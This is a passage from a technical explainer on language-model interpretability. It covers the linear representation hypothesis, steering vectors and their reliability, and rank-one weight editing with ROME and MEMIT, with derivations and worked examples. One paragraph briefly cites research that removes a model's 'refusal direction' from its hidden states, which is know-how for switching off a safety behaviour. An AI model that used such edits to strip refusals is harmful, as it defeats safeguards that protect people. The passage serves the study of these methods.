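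This steering test measures the same kind of inner products as the comparison of concept directions, so it adds less evidence than it seems to. Only the softmax comes after the last hidden state, so adding $\alpha\bar\lambda_W$ to that state changes the score of each word $y$ by exactly $\alpha\bar\lambda_W^\top\gamma(y)$. Most edits, however, change earlier hidden states, which later layers then process.

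Most pairs of separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. In LLaMA-2, most were also nearly orthogonal under the ordinary inner product, which surprised the researchers. In Gemma-2B, only the causal inner product gave the expected pattern.

Near-orthogonality is weak evidence, though, so the result for Gemma is less impressive than it first looks. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, as in LLaMA-2 7B, the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. The causal inner product also amounts to whitening, a change of coordinates that turns the covariance matrix into the identity. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that whitening can make random vectors nearly orthogonal when no causal separability is involved.

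### Categories and hierarchies

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite to serve as a counterfactual, as "queen" does for "king". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to such concepts by giving each feature a vector with a definite length as well as a direction.

A category with several values then becomes a shape whose corners are the vectors for those values. If the model can produce every possible mix of probabilities over the values, the shape is a simplex, which is a triangle for three values and a tetrahedron for four. Mammal, bird, reptile and fish would therefore take up three dimensions. This matches Wang and colleagues' theory, in which a concept with $L$ values takes up at most $L - 1$ dimensions.

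One theory holds that hierarchies of concepts correspond to right angles between vectors. The vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal" should be orthogonal to the vector for "animal", so that shifting a representation from "animal" toward "mammal" doesn't change how strongly it represents "animal". Park and colleagues tested this in Gemma and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words into a hierarchy, and reported that the results support the theory.

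Critics found the same geometry in places where the theory gives no reason to expect it. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on LessWrong, reports that the orthogonality and the shapes occur "practically everywhere". Lee and colleagues identify a problem with the comparison to random vectors. Suppose we replace "animal" with a random vector $r$ and repeat the test on "mammal", $m$. The product is

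$$(m - r)^\top r = m^\top r - \lVert r \rVert^2 \approx -\lVert r \rVert^2,$$

because $m$ and $r$ are nearly orthogonal in a high-dimensional space. For vectors of equal length, this gives a cosine of about $-0.7$. The random control fails the test because of how the test subtracts vectors, so the contrast between it and the real hierarchy says little about how the model represents animals.

### Several hypotheses under one name

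Lee and colleagues count 2 new papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They find that many of these papers justify a method by assuming the hypothesis without testing it.

The claim that features are directions has a strong and a weak version. The strong version, that all features are directions, is false. Language models represent days of the week on a circle, which makes sense because Monday follows Sunday, and a line would put them at opposite ends. For two-digit addition, some models represent numbers on a spiral. Many examples support the weak version, that some features are directions, but no single counterexample can refute it.

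Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to name the model, layer, definition of the feature and data. Results vary with all of these. GloVe, an early set of word embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found linear representations for relations whose terms often appear together in text, such as country and capital, but not for those whose terms appear together less often, such as company and chief executive.

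The layer matters for the theory too. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) addresses why linear structure arises, and Lee and colleagues summarize its answer as an effect of the softmax and the training loss. But this account and Park and colleagues' theorems both start from the formula for the next word's probability, so neither applies rigorously to earlier layers.

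Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, divide the hypothesis up differently. They ask what happens to each version when we describe the same hidden states in new coordinates, replacing $h$ with $Ah$. (The "group" of the title is the set of coordinate changes that a researcher treats as making no real difference.)

| Version | Claim | In the new coordinates |
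|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Changing the concept adds a fixed vector $v$ | $v$ becomes $Av$ |
| Decoding | A probe $w^\top h$ recovers the concept | $w$ becomes $A^{-\top}w$ |
| Superposition | $h = b + \sum_i x_i W_i$, a sum of feature vectors | $W_i$ becomes $AW_i$, and each amount $x_i$ stays the same |
| Subspace | The concept occupies $k$ dimensions | It still occupies $k$ dimensions |

A probe and a steering vector are both lists of several thousand numbers, but they transform differently, as $\bar\gamma_W$ and $\bar\lambda_W$ did in the worked example. Treating one as the other requires choosing an inner product.

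None of these versions requires angles or lengths, but the usual evidence for them does. $A$ preserves cosine similarities only if it rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales the space, and it preserves lengths only if it doesn't rescale. Yao and colleagues cite research on refusal, a model's habit of declining harmful requests, as an example. The researchers added a vector to hidden states at its full length. Separately, they removed the hidden states' component along that vector, an edit that doesn't depend on the vector's length. Both edits worked, and the researchers presented both as evidence for a single refusal direction, although the edits test different claims.

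In the middle layers, either the decoding or the displacement version can hold without the other. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tested function vectors, which researchers compute from examples of a task in the prompt and add to hidden states to make the model perform it. Across 12 tasks and 6 models, steering often worked even though the logit lens, which reads a hidden state using the output word vectors, could not find the right answer at any intermediate layer. The reverse, where the logit lens found the answer but steering failed, occurred in only 3 of the 72 combinations of task and model. In their betting experiment, Walsh and Barkett also found that reading could succeed where steering failed.

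### One vector, four tasks

The most striking counterexamples come from *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026), a note that tests two principles Chris Olah of Anthropic set out in 2024. The first is that adding the vectors for two features represents both features together. For example, adding a model's vectors for feedback and informal writing should give a vector for informal feedback. The second is that a longer vector means a more intense feature, or more confidence that the feature is present.

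Hewitt learned his steering vectors by gradient descent. He adjusted each vector to make example responses with the desired behavior more likely, with a penalty for moving the model's predictions too far from the original ones. One task was to make the model write with negative sentiment. A training example pairs a request for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop with a response in that tone. He used another language model to judge the results.

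In the first experiment, he trained a single vector $v$ together with four strengths. Adding $\alpha_1 v$ steered the model toward only the first task, adding $\alpha_2 v$ toward only the second, and so on for all four. Changing the vector's length therefore changed the task, whereas a longer vector should have produced more of the same behavior if length meant intensity.

In the second experiment, he trained two vectors, $v_1$ and $v_2$, each of which steers the model well for its own task. When he added both at once, the model carried out a third, unrelated task instead of combining the two behaviors.

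It may seem odd that a network could respond this way, but a few MLP units are enough to do it. Let $r(z) = \max(z, 0)$, a common nonlinear function, and let $\alpha$ be the strength of the added vector. The expression

$$r(\alpha - 1) - 2r(\alpha - 2) + r(\alpha - 3)$$

is 0 up to strength 1, rises to 1 at strength 2, and is 0 again from strength 3 onward. Later layers could attach one behavior to this bump and other behaviors to bumps at other strengths. Similarly, if $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of two vectors, $r(a + b - 1)$ is 0 when either vector is present alone at strength 1, and 1 when both are. This toy example shows that the behavior is possible, though Hewitt's vectors may work differently.

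The experiments show that neither principle holds in general. Researchers can't assume that a steering vector tested at one strength will have more of the same effect at a higher strength, or that the effects of two vectors tested separately will combine. Hewitt recommends that researchers rely on strong evaluations and expect a network to process any intervention in a complex way.

Hewitt agrees that linear probes and steering vectors often work well and that some directions may be truly linear, which is the weak version of the hypothesis. Park and colleagues' theorems also still hold. At the last layer, the log odds between two words always change in proportion to the strength of the added vector, so they can't rise and then fall.

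### Which vectors count?

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that it concerns only the vectors a model itself uses. Gradient descent searched a space of thousands of dimensions for vectors with strange effects and found some. This shows how a network can respond to an unusual input, but the network may never produce such a vector in normal use. I think this is the best reply available, and it fits the evidence, since Hewitt's experiments show that such vectors exist but not that they are common.

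Hewitt anticipates the objection and sees no reason to call the usual alternatives, such as the mean difference, more natural than vectors learned by gradient descent. The learned vectors also steer better and do less damage to the text. He accepts that a good definition of naturalness might exist and asks anyone who relies on one to state it.

Features found by sparse autoencoders are one candidate for the directions that correspond to concepts. These networks learn to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. But ordinary steering vectors don't seem to match these features. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla took steering vectors for 950 concepts, from four steering methods and five layers of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and broke them down into dictionary features. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 components at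 most 0.4% of the time. Either the dictionaries miss the directions that matter for steering, or steering works without using the model's own features.

The vectors that a model's neurons add to the residual stream may be better candidates for concept directions. Each neuron in an MLP layer adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, moved these outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports the idea that these vectors have stable meanings, but it doesn't establish that the meanings combine additively when many neurons are active together.

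There is also evidence that different models arrive at similar geometry. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave one model the prompt "The capital of Germany is" and replaced its hidden state at "Germany" with another model's hidden state at "France", after rotating and rescaling it. The answer changed from Berlin to Paris. Across 12 models, the median success rate for such transfers was 41%, compared with 55% when the researchers used the model's own hidden state for "France". Maps more flexible than rotation and rescaling rarely did better. Rotation and uniform scaling preserve angles, so angles may carry shared information even though the training objective doesn't fix them. However, rotation preserves circles and spirals as well as straight lines, so the result doesn't show that each concept is a direction.

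Finally, a concept can look nonlinear because researchers are testing for a different concept from the one the model represents. Lee and colleagues describe a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. The model represented the board linearly, but in terms of "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. Defenders of the hypothesis can't explain every failure this way, because that would make it impossible to refute. The explanation is convincing for Othello because the researchers named the alternative concept and tested it.

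## How reliably do steering vectors change behavior?

A steering vector can be useful even if the linear representation hypothesis is false, as long as it changes the output in the intended way on the inputs that matter. Several groups have measured how often steering vectors do this, and most of them tested contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2024).

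### The standard recipe

The researcher collects pairs of texts that differ in the target behavior and in as little else as possible. A pair might be a multiple-choice question followed by a sycophantic answer, and the same question followed by an honest one. The researcher runs both texts through the model and records the hidden state at the last token, at one layer. The steering vector is the average difference over $n$ pairs:

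$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-)\big).$$

This is the same mean difference that Sadeghi and Becker compared with probe vectors. To steer, a program adds $cv$ to the hidden states at that layer while the model writes its answer. A negative strength $c$ steers the model away from the behavior. This method takes little compute and usually needs less data than fine-tuning.

*Representation Engineering* (Zou et al., 2023), an earlier paper that gave the field one of its names, proposed using hidden states to monitor and control properties such as honesty. It also included a version of the Eiffel Tower edit. Zou and colleagues took sentences that place the tower in Paris, made copies that place it in Rome, and steered the model with a vector computed from the two sets. In their examples, the model then placed the tower in Rome but kept the Louvre in Paris. These few examples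 show that the edit is possible, but they don't measure how often it works.

### Some behaviors are much easier to steer than others

Tan and colleagues published an early large test of steering vectors in 2024. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) summarizes the results of this and related work. Steering had the intended effect on average for many behaviors, but on some inputs it had no effect or the opposite effect. It didn't change some behaviors at all, and vectors often stopped working well when the prompt changed. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) found that results also vary across models and steering methods.

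A steering vector can make the desired answer more likely on average and still make it less likely on many inputs. For example, if a vector raises the log odds of the desired answer by 2 on 70% of inputs and lowers them by 1 on the other 30%, the average gain is 1.1.

Braun applied CAA to Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behavior and personality, and found that steering was more reliable when the differences between the hidden states of each training pair pointed in similar directions. For example, the differences $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$ average to $(3, 0)$, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with that average. The differences $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$ average to $(1, 0)$, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with it, so using this average as the steering vector describes neither pair well. Braun concludes that CAA fails when a single direction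 poorly approximates how the model represents the behavior.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested such predictors in six models from three families, using 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. For each dataset, they measured how quickly the model's preference for the desired answer rose as they increased the strength. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

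$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)},$$

which divides the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance within the two groups of hidden states. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 in each model. It was still 0.74 after they controlled for differences between datasets.

Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial data in which they knew the true direction of the feature. In these data, the ratio was high mainly when the mean difference had recovered that direction. This suggests that many failures come from a badly estimated vector, though a feature in a real model may not have a true direction to recover.

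The ratio is useful because researchers can compute it from the training pairs before they steer anything. But a correlation of 0.76 accounts for a little over half of the variation, so predictions based on the ratio will sometimes be wrong. The study used only multiple-choice questions and did not check whether easily steered models still write fluently.

### Would a different vector have done the same?

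Braun also computed vectors for the same behavior from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. So when a vector works, it's not obvious how much we can conclude about its particular direction.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, compared a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B with 960 other vectors, some random and some built from the same data in ways meant to scramble the concept. They scaled every vector to change the model's predictions on neutral text by about the same amount, then measured each vector's effect on 128 test items.

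| Cosine similarity with the CAA vector | Average effect, relative to the CAA vector |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Direction clearly matters, since vectors pointing the opposite way from the CAA vector had the opposite effect. But vectors at a right angle to it still produced more than a quarter of its effect, and vectors with a similarity of only 0.3 produced almost three quarters. The usual test, whether a steering vector beats random ones, is therefore weak. Random vectors in a space this large are nearly always close to a right angle with the CAA vector, and many other directions would also beat them.

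Steering worked less well when Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with vectors and test questions built from a different set of factual claims. It shifted Qwen's preferences in the intended direction but did not make the model's answers more accurate. Steering DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Gemma-3-27B improved neither measure.

They then tested Qwen and DeepSeek on 64 facts, with two prompts per fact, one where the user was wrong about it and one where the user was right, and scored the answers in two ways. Steering improved the scores in all four combinations of model and scoring method when the user was wrong, but worsened them in three of the four when the user was right. This matches what Buchan found in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and suggests that these vectors partly make a model disagree with the user, whether or not the user is correct.

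Three people also rated the models' free-form answers. When the user was wrong, steering raised the share of DeepSeek's answers that gave the correct fact by 17 percentage points, without a loss when the user was right. The gain for Qwen was under 2 points, even though Qwen had been more promising on the multiple-choice measures. Those measures are therefore a poor substitute for reading what a steered model writes.

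Sycophancy may be unusually hard to steer. In the same study, vectors that switched the output from English to French passed a strict comparison with random and scrambled vectors in both models, by a very wide margin in Qwen. Language shows up in almost every word, whereas sycophancy depends on how an answer relates to the user's opinion and to the facts.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

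*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) splits the effect of a small edit into three factors to explain why the same vector works on one input and fails on another.

They measure a concept by the total probability of the next tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Let $r$ be a vector with a 1 for each of these tokens and a 0 for every other token, so that the total is $r^\top p$. Adding a small vector $v$ to a hidden state changes the token scores by about $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the remaining layers respond to small changes at that point. After the softmax, the probability of token $i$ changes by

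$$\Delta p_i \approx p_i\Big((Jv)_i - \sum_j p_j (Jv)_j\Big).$$

A token therefore gains probability only if its score rises by more than the average. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives a covariance, weighted by the probabilities $p$, which is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation:

$$r^\top \Delta p \approx \underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}} \; \underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}} \; \underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)}_{\text{alignment}}.$$

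Capacity is how much the edit changes the output at all. Shafran and Geva measured it in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that most directions barely affect the output. The output's sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about 1% of the dimensions in the residual stream. These directions change with the context. Mean-difference vectors had 26% more capacity than probe vectors, which helps explain why probe vectors tend to steer worse.

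Responsiveness depends on how likely the concept's tokens already are. If their total probability is $q$, then $\sigma_p(r) = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. This is 0.5 when $q$ is one half and about 0.03 when $q$ is one in a thousand. The term doesn't contain $v$, so a better vector can't raise it. In the experiments, while the text stayed mostly fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%.

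Alignment measures whether an edit favors the concept's tokens over others. As an example, Shafran and Geva added a vector for green to a model's representations of the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". Edits had the highest capacity at the last token, but alignment there was only 0.14. At the word "green", alignment was 0.88, and an edit had 3.2 times as large an effect on the model's final prediction.

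They also computed the direction that would most raise each concept's probability in a given context, and it varied widely between contexts. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts were nearly orthogonal. In later layers the directions were more alike, but in most models their average cosine similarity stayed below 0.2.

A similarity of 0.2 is far more than chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, which helps explain why a fixed vector works at all under these conditions. If many unit vectors all have a similarity of 0.2 with each other, their average has a similarity of about $\sqrt{0.2}$, or 0.45, with each of them. A fixed vector can therefore work moderately well in most contexts without being the best choice in any. This would produce the pattern in the reliability studies, where the average effect is positive but many individual effects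 are weak or reversed.

The formula is exact only for very small edits, so Shafran and Geva tested it with ordinary steering. They added mean-difference vectors for 50 concepts to the hidden states for 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarter on each factor. Steering's effect was 84% smaller when capacity was low and 95% smaller when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, steering made the concept less likely. These results apply most directly to concepts that particular words express. Sycophancy is harder to capture in a list of tokens, because whether "yes" is sycophantic depends on the question.

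### Choosing better directions

Probes may steer badly because they use directions with little capacity. To avoid this, Shafran and Geva trained "causal probes" that could use only the 128 directions with the highest average capacity for each concept. The median improvement in steering over ordinary probes ranged from 17% in Llama to 118% in Gemma, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. But causal probes often performed about the same as the mean difference, which is easier to compute, so the method improves probes more than it improves steering in general. Its vectors are also still fixed, although the best direction depends on the context.

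Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, instead adjust the edit to each input and confine it to a subspace that passes an interchange test. In one of their tasks, the model answers multiple-choice questions, and the concept is the position of the correct option. They take hidden states $h_b$ and $h_s$ from two questions and swap the part in a small subspace:

$$h_{\text{new}} = (I - P)\,h_b + P\,h_s.$$

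This edit has the same form as the one in concept algebra, with hidden states in place of scores. Suppose the correct answer is option 2 in the first question and option 4 in the second. If the subspace encodes the position of the answer, the model should now choose option 4 in the first question. Muratore and Mathis use gradient descent to find a subspace in which such swaps have the predicted effect. They don't need to know the correct answers, because they compare the result of each swap with the model's own answer to the second question.

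At the same time, they train a small controller that works without a second question. It computes an edit inside the subspace from the difference between the answer probabilities the user wants and those the model gives. If the model already gives the requested probabilities, the edit is zero, whereas a CAA vector is added at the same strength whether or not a change is needed.

In Gemma-2-2B, the edited model gave the requested answer to 94.8% of new multiple-choice requests. On a task about carrying a digit in addition, the figure was 63.7%, compared with 50% by chance.

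The joint training may contribute more to this result than the interchange test does. Muratore and Mathis also attached the controller to subspaces chosen in other ways. On the multiple-choice task, it succeeded 81.7% of the time in a subspace from an established method that also trains on interchanges, and 83.9% of the time in one made of the hidden states' principal components, which involves no interchange test. Their method also requires a short list of possible answers for each prompt, and it's hard to see what that list would be for honesty or flattery.

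### Prompting and fine-tuning as rivals

In AxBench, a benchmark on Gemma-2 models, prompting beat every representation-based method. The benchmark covers 500 concepts, such as words about sensory experiences. A language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, so a method gets no credit for inserting a concept into incoherent text.

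When AxBench appeared in 2025, prompting ranked first and fine-tuning second. Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard* lists results for concept detection and steering. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen text containing the concept above a randomly chosen text without it.

| Method | Detection (maximum 1) | Steering (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
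| ReFT-r1, a trained vector | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The gap between detecting a concept and steering with it is even larger here than in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. The linear probe is almost the best detector on the list but the worst steering method.

Newer steering methods have come closer to matching prompting. RePS, another way of training steering vectors, averages 0.720. HyperSteer, which trains a second network to produce steering vectors on request, now has the highest average at 0.917, but that covers only two of the four settings, and prompting averages 0.903 on the same two. The best trained steering method therefore roughly matches a good prompt on this benchmark.

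Model size also matters. Prompting scores about 0.7 in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and over 1.07 in the 9-billion one, while the mean difference scores about the same in both. Larger models follow instructions better, so prompting probably has a bigger lead over simple steering vectors in today's strongest models than in these two.

Some of the low scores may reflect how the benchmark applied a method. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders. They relabeled the autoencoders' features by matching them with tags on Stack Exchange posts, and they chose a separate strength for each feature, whereas AxBench used one strength for all. Steering then came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, but still fell short of prompting. They also kept only the 50 best matches between features and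 tags, after discarding features that seemed unlikely to affect the output. The result shows that some features steer well, but a user who wants to control a particular concept may still find no good feature for it.

### New words and single neurons

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) control a concept by adding a word to the model's vocabulary. They write prompts such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, and pair them with responses that show the concept. They also include the model's usual responses as examples to avoid. They then train only the new word's embedding, using gradient descent. This learned vector enters the model at the input, and only where the user writes the word.

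Researchers tested new words for seven simple concepts in Gemma-3-4B-IT and measured how much of the gap between the model's usual responses and the training examples each word closed. The figure was between 95% and 105% for six concepts, including flattery, refusal and wrong answers, but only 36% for long answers. On five concepts from AxBench, the new words scored between 1.54 and 1.91, while prompts describing the concept scored between 1.72 and 1.92. These scores aren't comparable with the leaderboard, because the model and the judge were different, but they suggest that one new word can do about as well as a full description.

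Because the vector behaves like a word, users can put it in ordinary sentences. Hewitt and colleagues found that requests combining two new words, or negating one, worked quite well. Hewitt later showed that steering vectors don't reliably combine in this way.

Users can also ask the model what the word means. Gemma's synonyms for a word trained to produce single-sentence answers unexpectedly included "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" instead of using the new word cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median response from a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Gemma's longer descriptions of the new words, when used as prompts, closed 83% of the gap on average. Researchers can therefore check what a learned vector does by asking the model, which they can't do with a plain steering vector.

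Steering vectors may not need to be trained if the model already contains suitable ones. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered open-weight models with the fixed vectors that individual MLP neurons add to the residual stream. To choose a neuron, they or a Claude agent looked at the passages that activate it most, automated descriptions of it, and the tokens its output vector promotes. They report that these vectors steer about as well as trained methods and require no labeled examples.

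It helps to look at both what activates a neuron and what the neuron writes. In their companion post, Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that writes the token "John" in response to two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John, so someone searching those descriptions for a way to write "John" would miss it.

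An editor can also build steering into the weights, with a strength that depends on the input, as it does for a neuron. In November 2026, a widely read blog post reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved the math performance of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often got stuck repeating itself, by writing a program that changed its weights. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, show that the edit is a form of steering. Astra had written short texts with and without repetition and used them to compute a direction $u$, much as in CAA. It then changed the output matrices of some MLP layers. If $W$ is such a matrix and $a$ is its input, an edit of this kind gives

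$$(W + u s^\top)\,a = Wa + (s^\top a)\,u.$$

The edited layer adds the fixed vector $u$ with strength $s^\top a$, which depends on the current input. Wang, Hsu and colleagues improved the result further by training $s$, the vector used to compute this strength.

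## Meng et al.: rewriting facts in a model's weights

In 2022, Meng and colleagues had already used this kind of edit, $W + us^\top$, to change facts stored in a model's weights. For the edit to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, $s$ has to respond strongly to the model's representation of the tower and weakly to everything else, and $u$ has to encode the new location.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object. Before making an edit, they had to decide which of the model's many matrices to change.

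### Causal tracing

They chose the matrix with a method they call causal tracing, which runs the model on the same prompt three times. For example, the model should complete the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the researchers record every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so the model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
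3. In the last run, they add the same noise but reset one hidden state, at one token and one layer, to its clean value. The later layers then compute as usual. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" is that hidden state's indirect effect.

They repeated the third run for every token and layer, and averaged the results over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, completed correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27% to 8.5%. Restoring only the layer 15 hidden state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the loss. Restoring hidden states at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its prediction there.

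A hidden state combines the outputs of attention and MLP layers, so Meng et al. next restored each kind of output separately, ten layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. When they restored a hidden state but kept the MLP outputs at that token corrupted, hidden states in the lowest layers lost their effect. This suggests that those states matter because of what the MLP layers do with them. Keeping the attention outputs corrupted instead did not have the same effect.

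From this, Meng and colleagues hypothesize that the model recalls a fact in two steps. When the model reaches the end of the subject's name, the middle MLP layers add properties of the subject to the residual stream. Attention in higher layers then copies the information to the end of the prompt.

Some examples differ from the average. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi", and for "Madame de Montesson" it was "Madame". The result also depends on using enough noise, because weaker noise barely reduces the model's accuracy and leaves little to restore. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) raises a more basic doubt about whether a place that matters for recalling a fact is the best place to change it.

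### A weight matrix as a memory

ROME changes the second matrix of one MLP layer. This matrix, $W$, maps an input $k$, called the key, to an output $v = Wk$, called the value. At the last token of "Eiffel Tower", the key represents the tower, and the value is what the layer adds to the residual stream about it. In this view, which goes back to work on associative memory from 1972, the matrix stores key-value pairs. If the keys are the columns of $K_0$ and the corresponding values are the columns of $V_0$, then $WK_0 \approx V_0$.

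If all keys were perpendicular, an editor could change one value without affecting any other. But each key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 entries, so at most 6,400 keys can be perpendicular to one another. The model has presumably learned many more associations than that, so some keys must overlap, and the editor has to change one value while disturbing the others as little as possible.

Let $k_*$ be the key for the tower, $v_*$ the value that makes the model answer "Rome", and $r = v_* - Wk_*$ the change the editor wants. ROME looks for a new matrix $\hat W$ that minimizes the squared error on the old pairs, subject to $\hat W k_* = v_*$. The derivation assumes that training left $W$ at the least-squares optimum, which means

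$$W K_0K_0^\top = V_0K_0^\top.$$

With a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ for the constraint, the condition for $\hat W$ is

$$\hat W K_0K_0^\top = V_0K_0^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing $C_0 = K_0K_0^\top$ gives $(\hat W - W)C_0 = \Lambda k_*^\top$. The constraint then fixes $\Lambda$, and the edit $\Delta = \hat W - W$ is

$$\Delta_{\text{ROME}} = \frac{r\,(C_0^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C_0^{-1}k_*}.$$

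Nobody can list the keys a model learned in training, but the formula needs only $C_0$. Meng and colleagues estimate $C_0$, up to a constant that cancels out, from 100,000 keys that the model produces when it processes Wikipedia text.

The edit is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, hence the name Rank-One Model Editing. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the trace this structure leaves in the weights to work out which layer and relation someone has edited.

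ROME's formula contains both a probe and a steering vector. The row vector $C_0^{-1}k_*$ works like a probe for the tower and, like other good probes, gives less weight to directions in which keys vary a lot. The column vector $r$ is the steering vector, which the layer adds when the probe responds.

MEMIT inserts many facts at once. Stack the new keys as the columns of $K$ and the wanted changes as the columns of $R$. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* drops the constraint and minimizes the total squared error over old and new pairs together. If $V$ holds the new values, the optimum satisfies

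$$(W + \Delta)(C_0 + KK^\top) = V_0K_0^\top + VK^\top.$$

Subtracting the equation for $W$ leaves $\Delta(C_0 + KK^\top) = (V - WK)K^\top$. Since $R = V - WK$,

$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = RK^\top(C_0 + KK^\top)^{-1}.$$

The formulas don't depend on the assumption that training leaves a matrix at a least-squares optimum, which may seem doubtful since no one trains language models that way. In *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024) derive the same two solutions from the aim of keeping the layer's outputs for old keys close to what they were before the edit.

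### An example with two dimensions

Suppose the old keys are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so that

$$C_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the editor wants a change $r$ at the new key $k_* = (1, 1)$.

For ROME, $C_0^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$ and $k_*^\top C_0^{-1}k_* = 1.25$. Dividing gives the row vector $(0.2, 0.8)$, so $\Delta$ adds $r$ times the dot product of the input with $(0.2, 0.8)$. For MEMIT,

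$$C_0 + k_*k_*^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_*^\top(C_0 + k_*k_*^\top)^{-1} = \left(\tfrac{1}{9}, \tfrac{4}{9}\right).$$

| Input | Change under ROME | Change under MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$, the edited key | $r$ | $0.56r$ |
| $(1, 0)$ | $0.2r$ | $0.11r$ |
| $(0, 1)$ | $0.8r$ | $0.44r$ |

ROME's constraint is hard, so the edited key gets exactly the change the editor wanted. However, an unrelated subject whose key is $(0, 1)$ gets 80% of the same change. Any other edit that met the constraint would have a larger total squared disturbance of the two old keys. ROME's total is $0.4^2 + 0.8^2 = 0.8$ (in units of $\lVert r \rVert^2$). An edit that weighted the two directions equally, with the row vector $(0.5, 0.5)$, would disturb the key $(2, 0)$ by a full $r$ and bring the total to 1.25.

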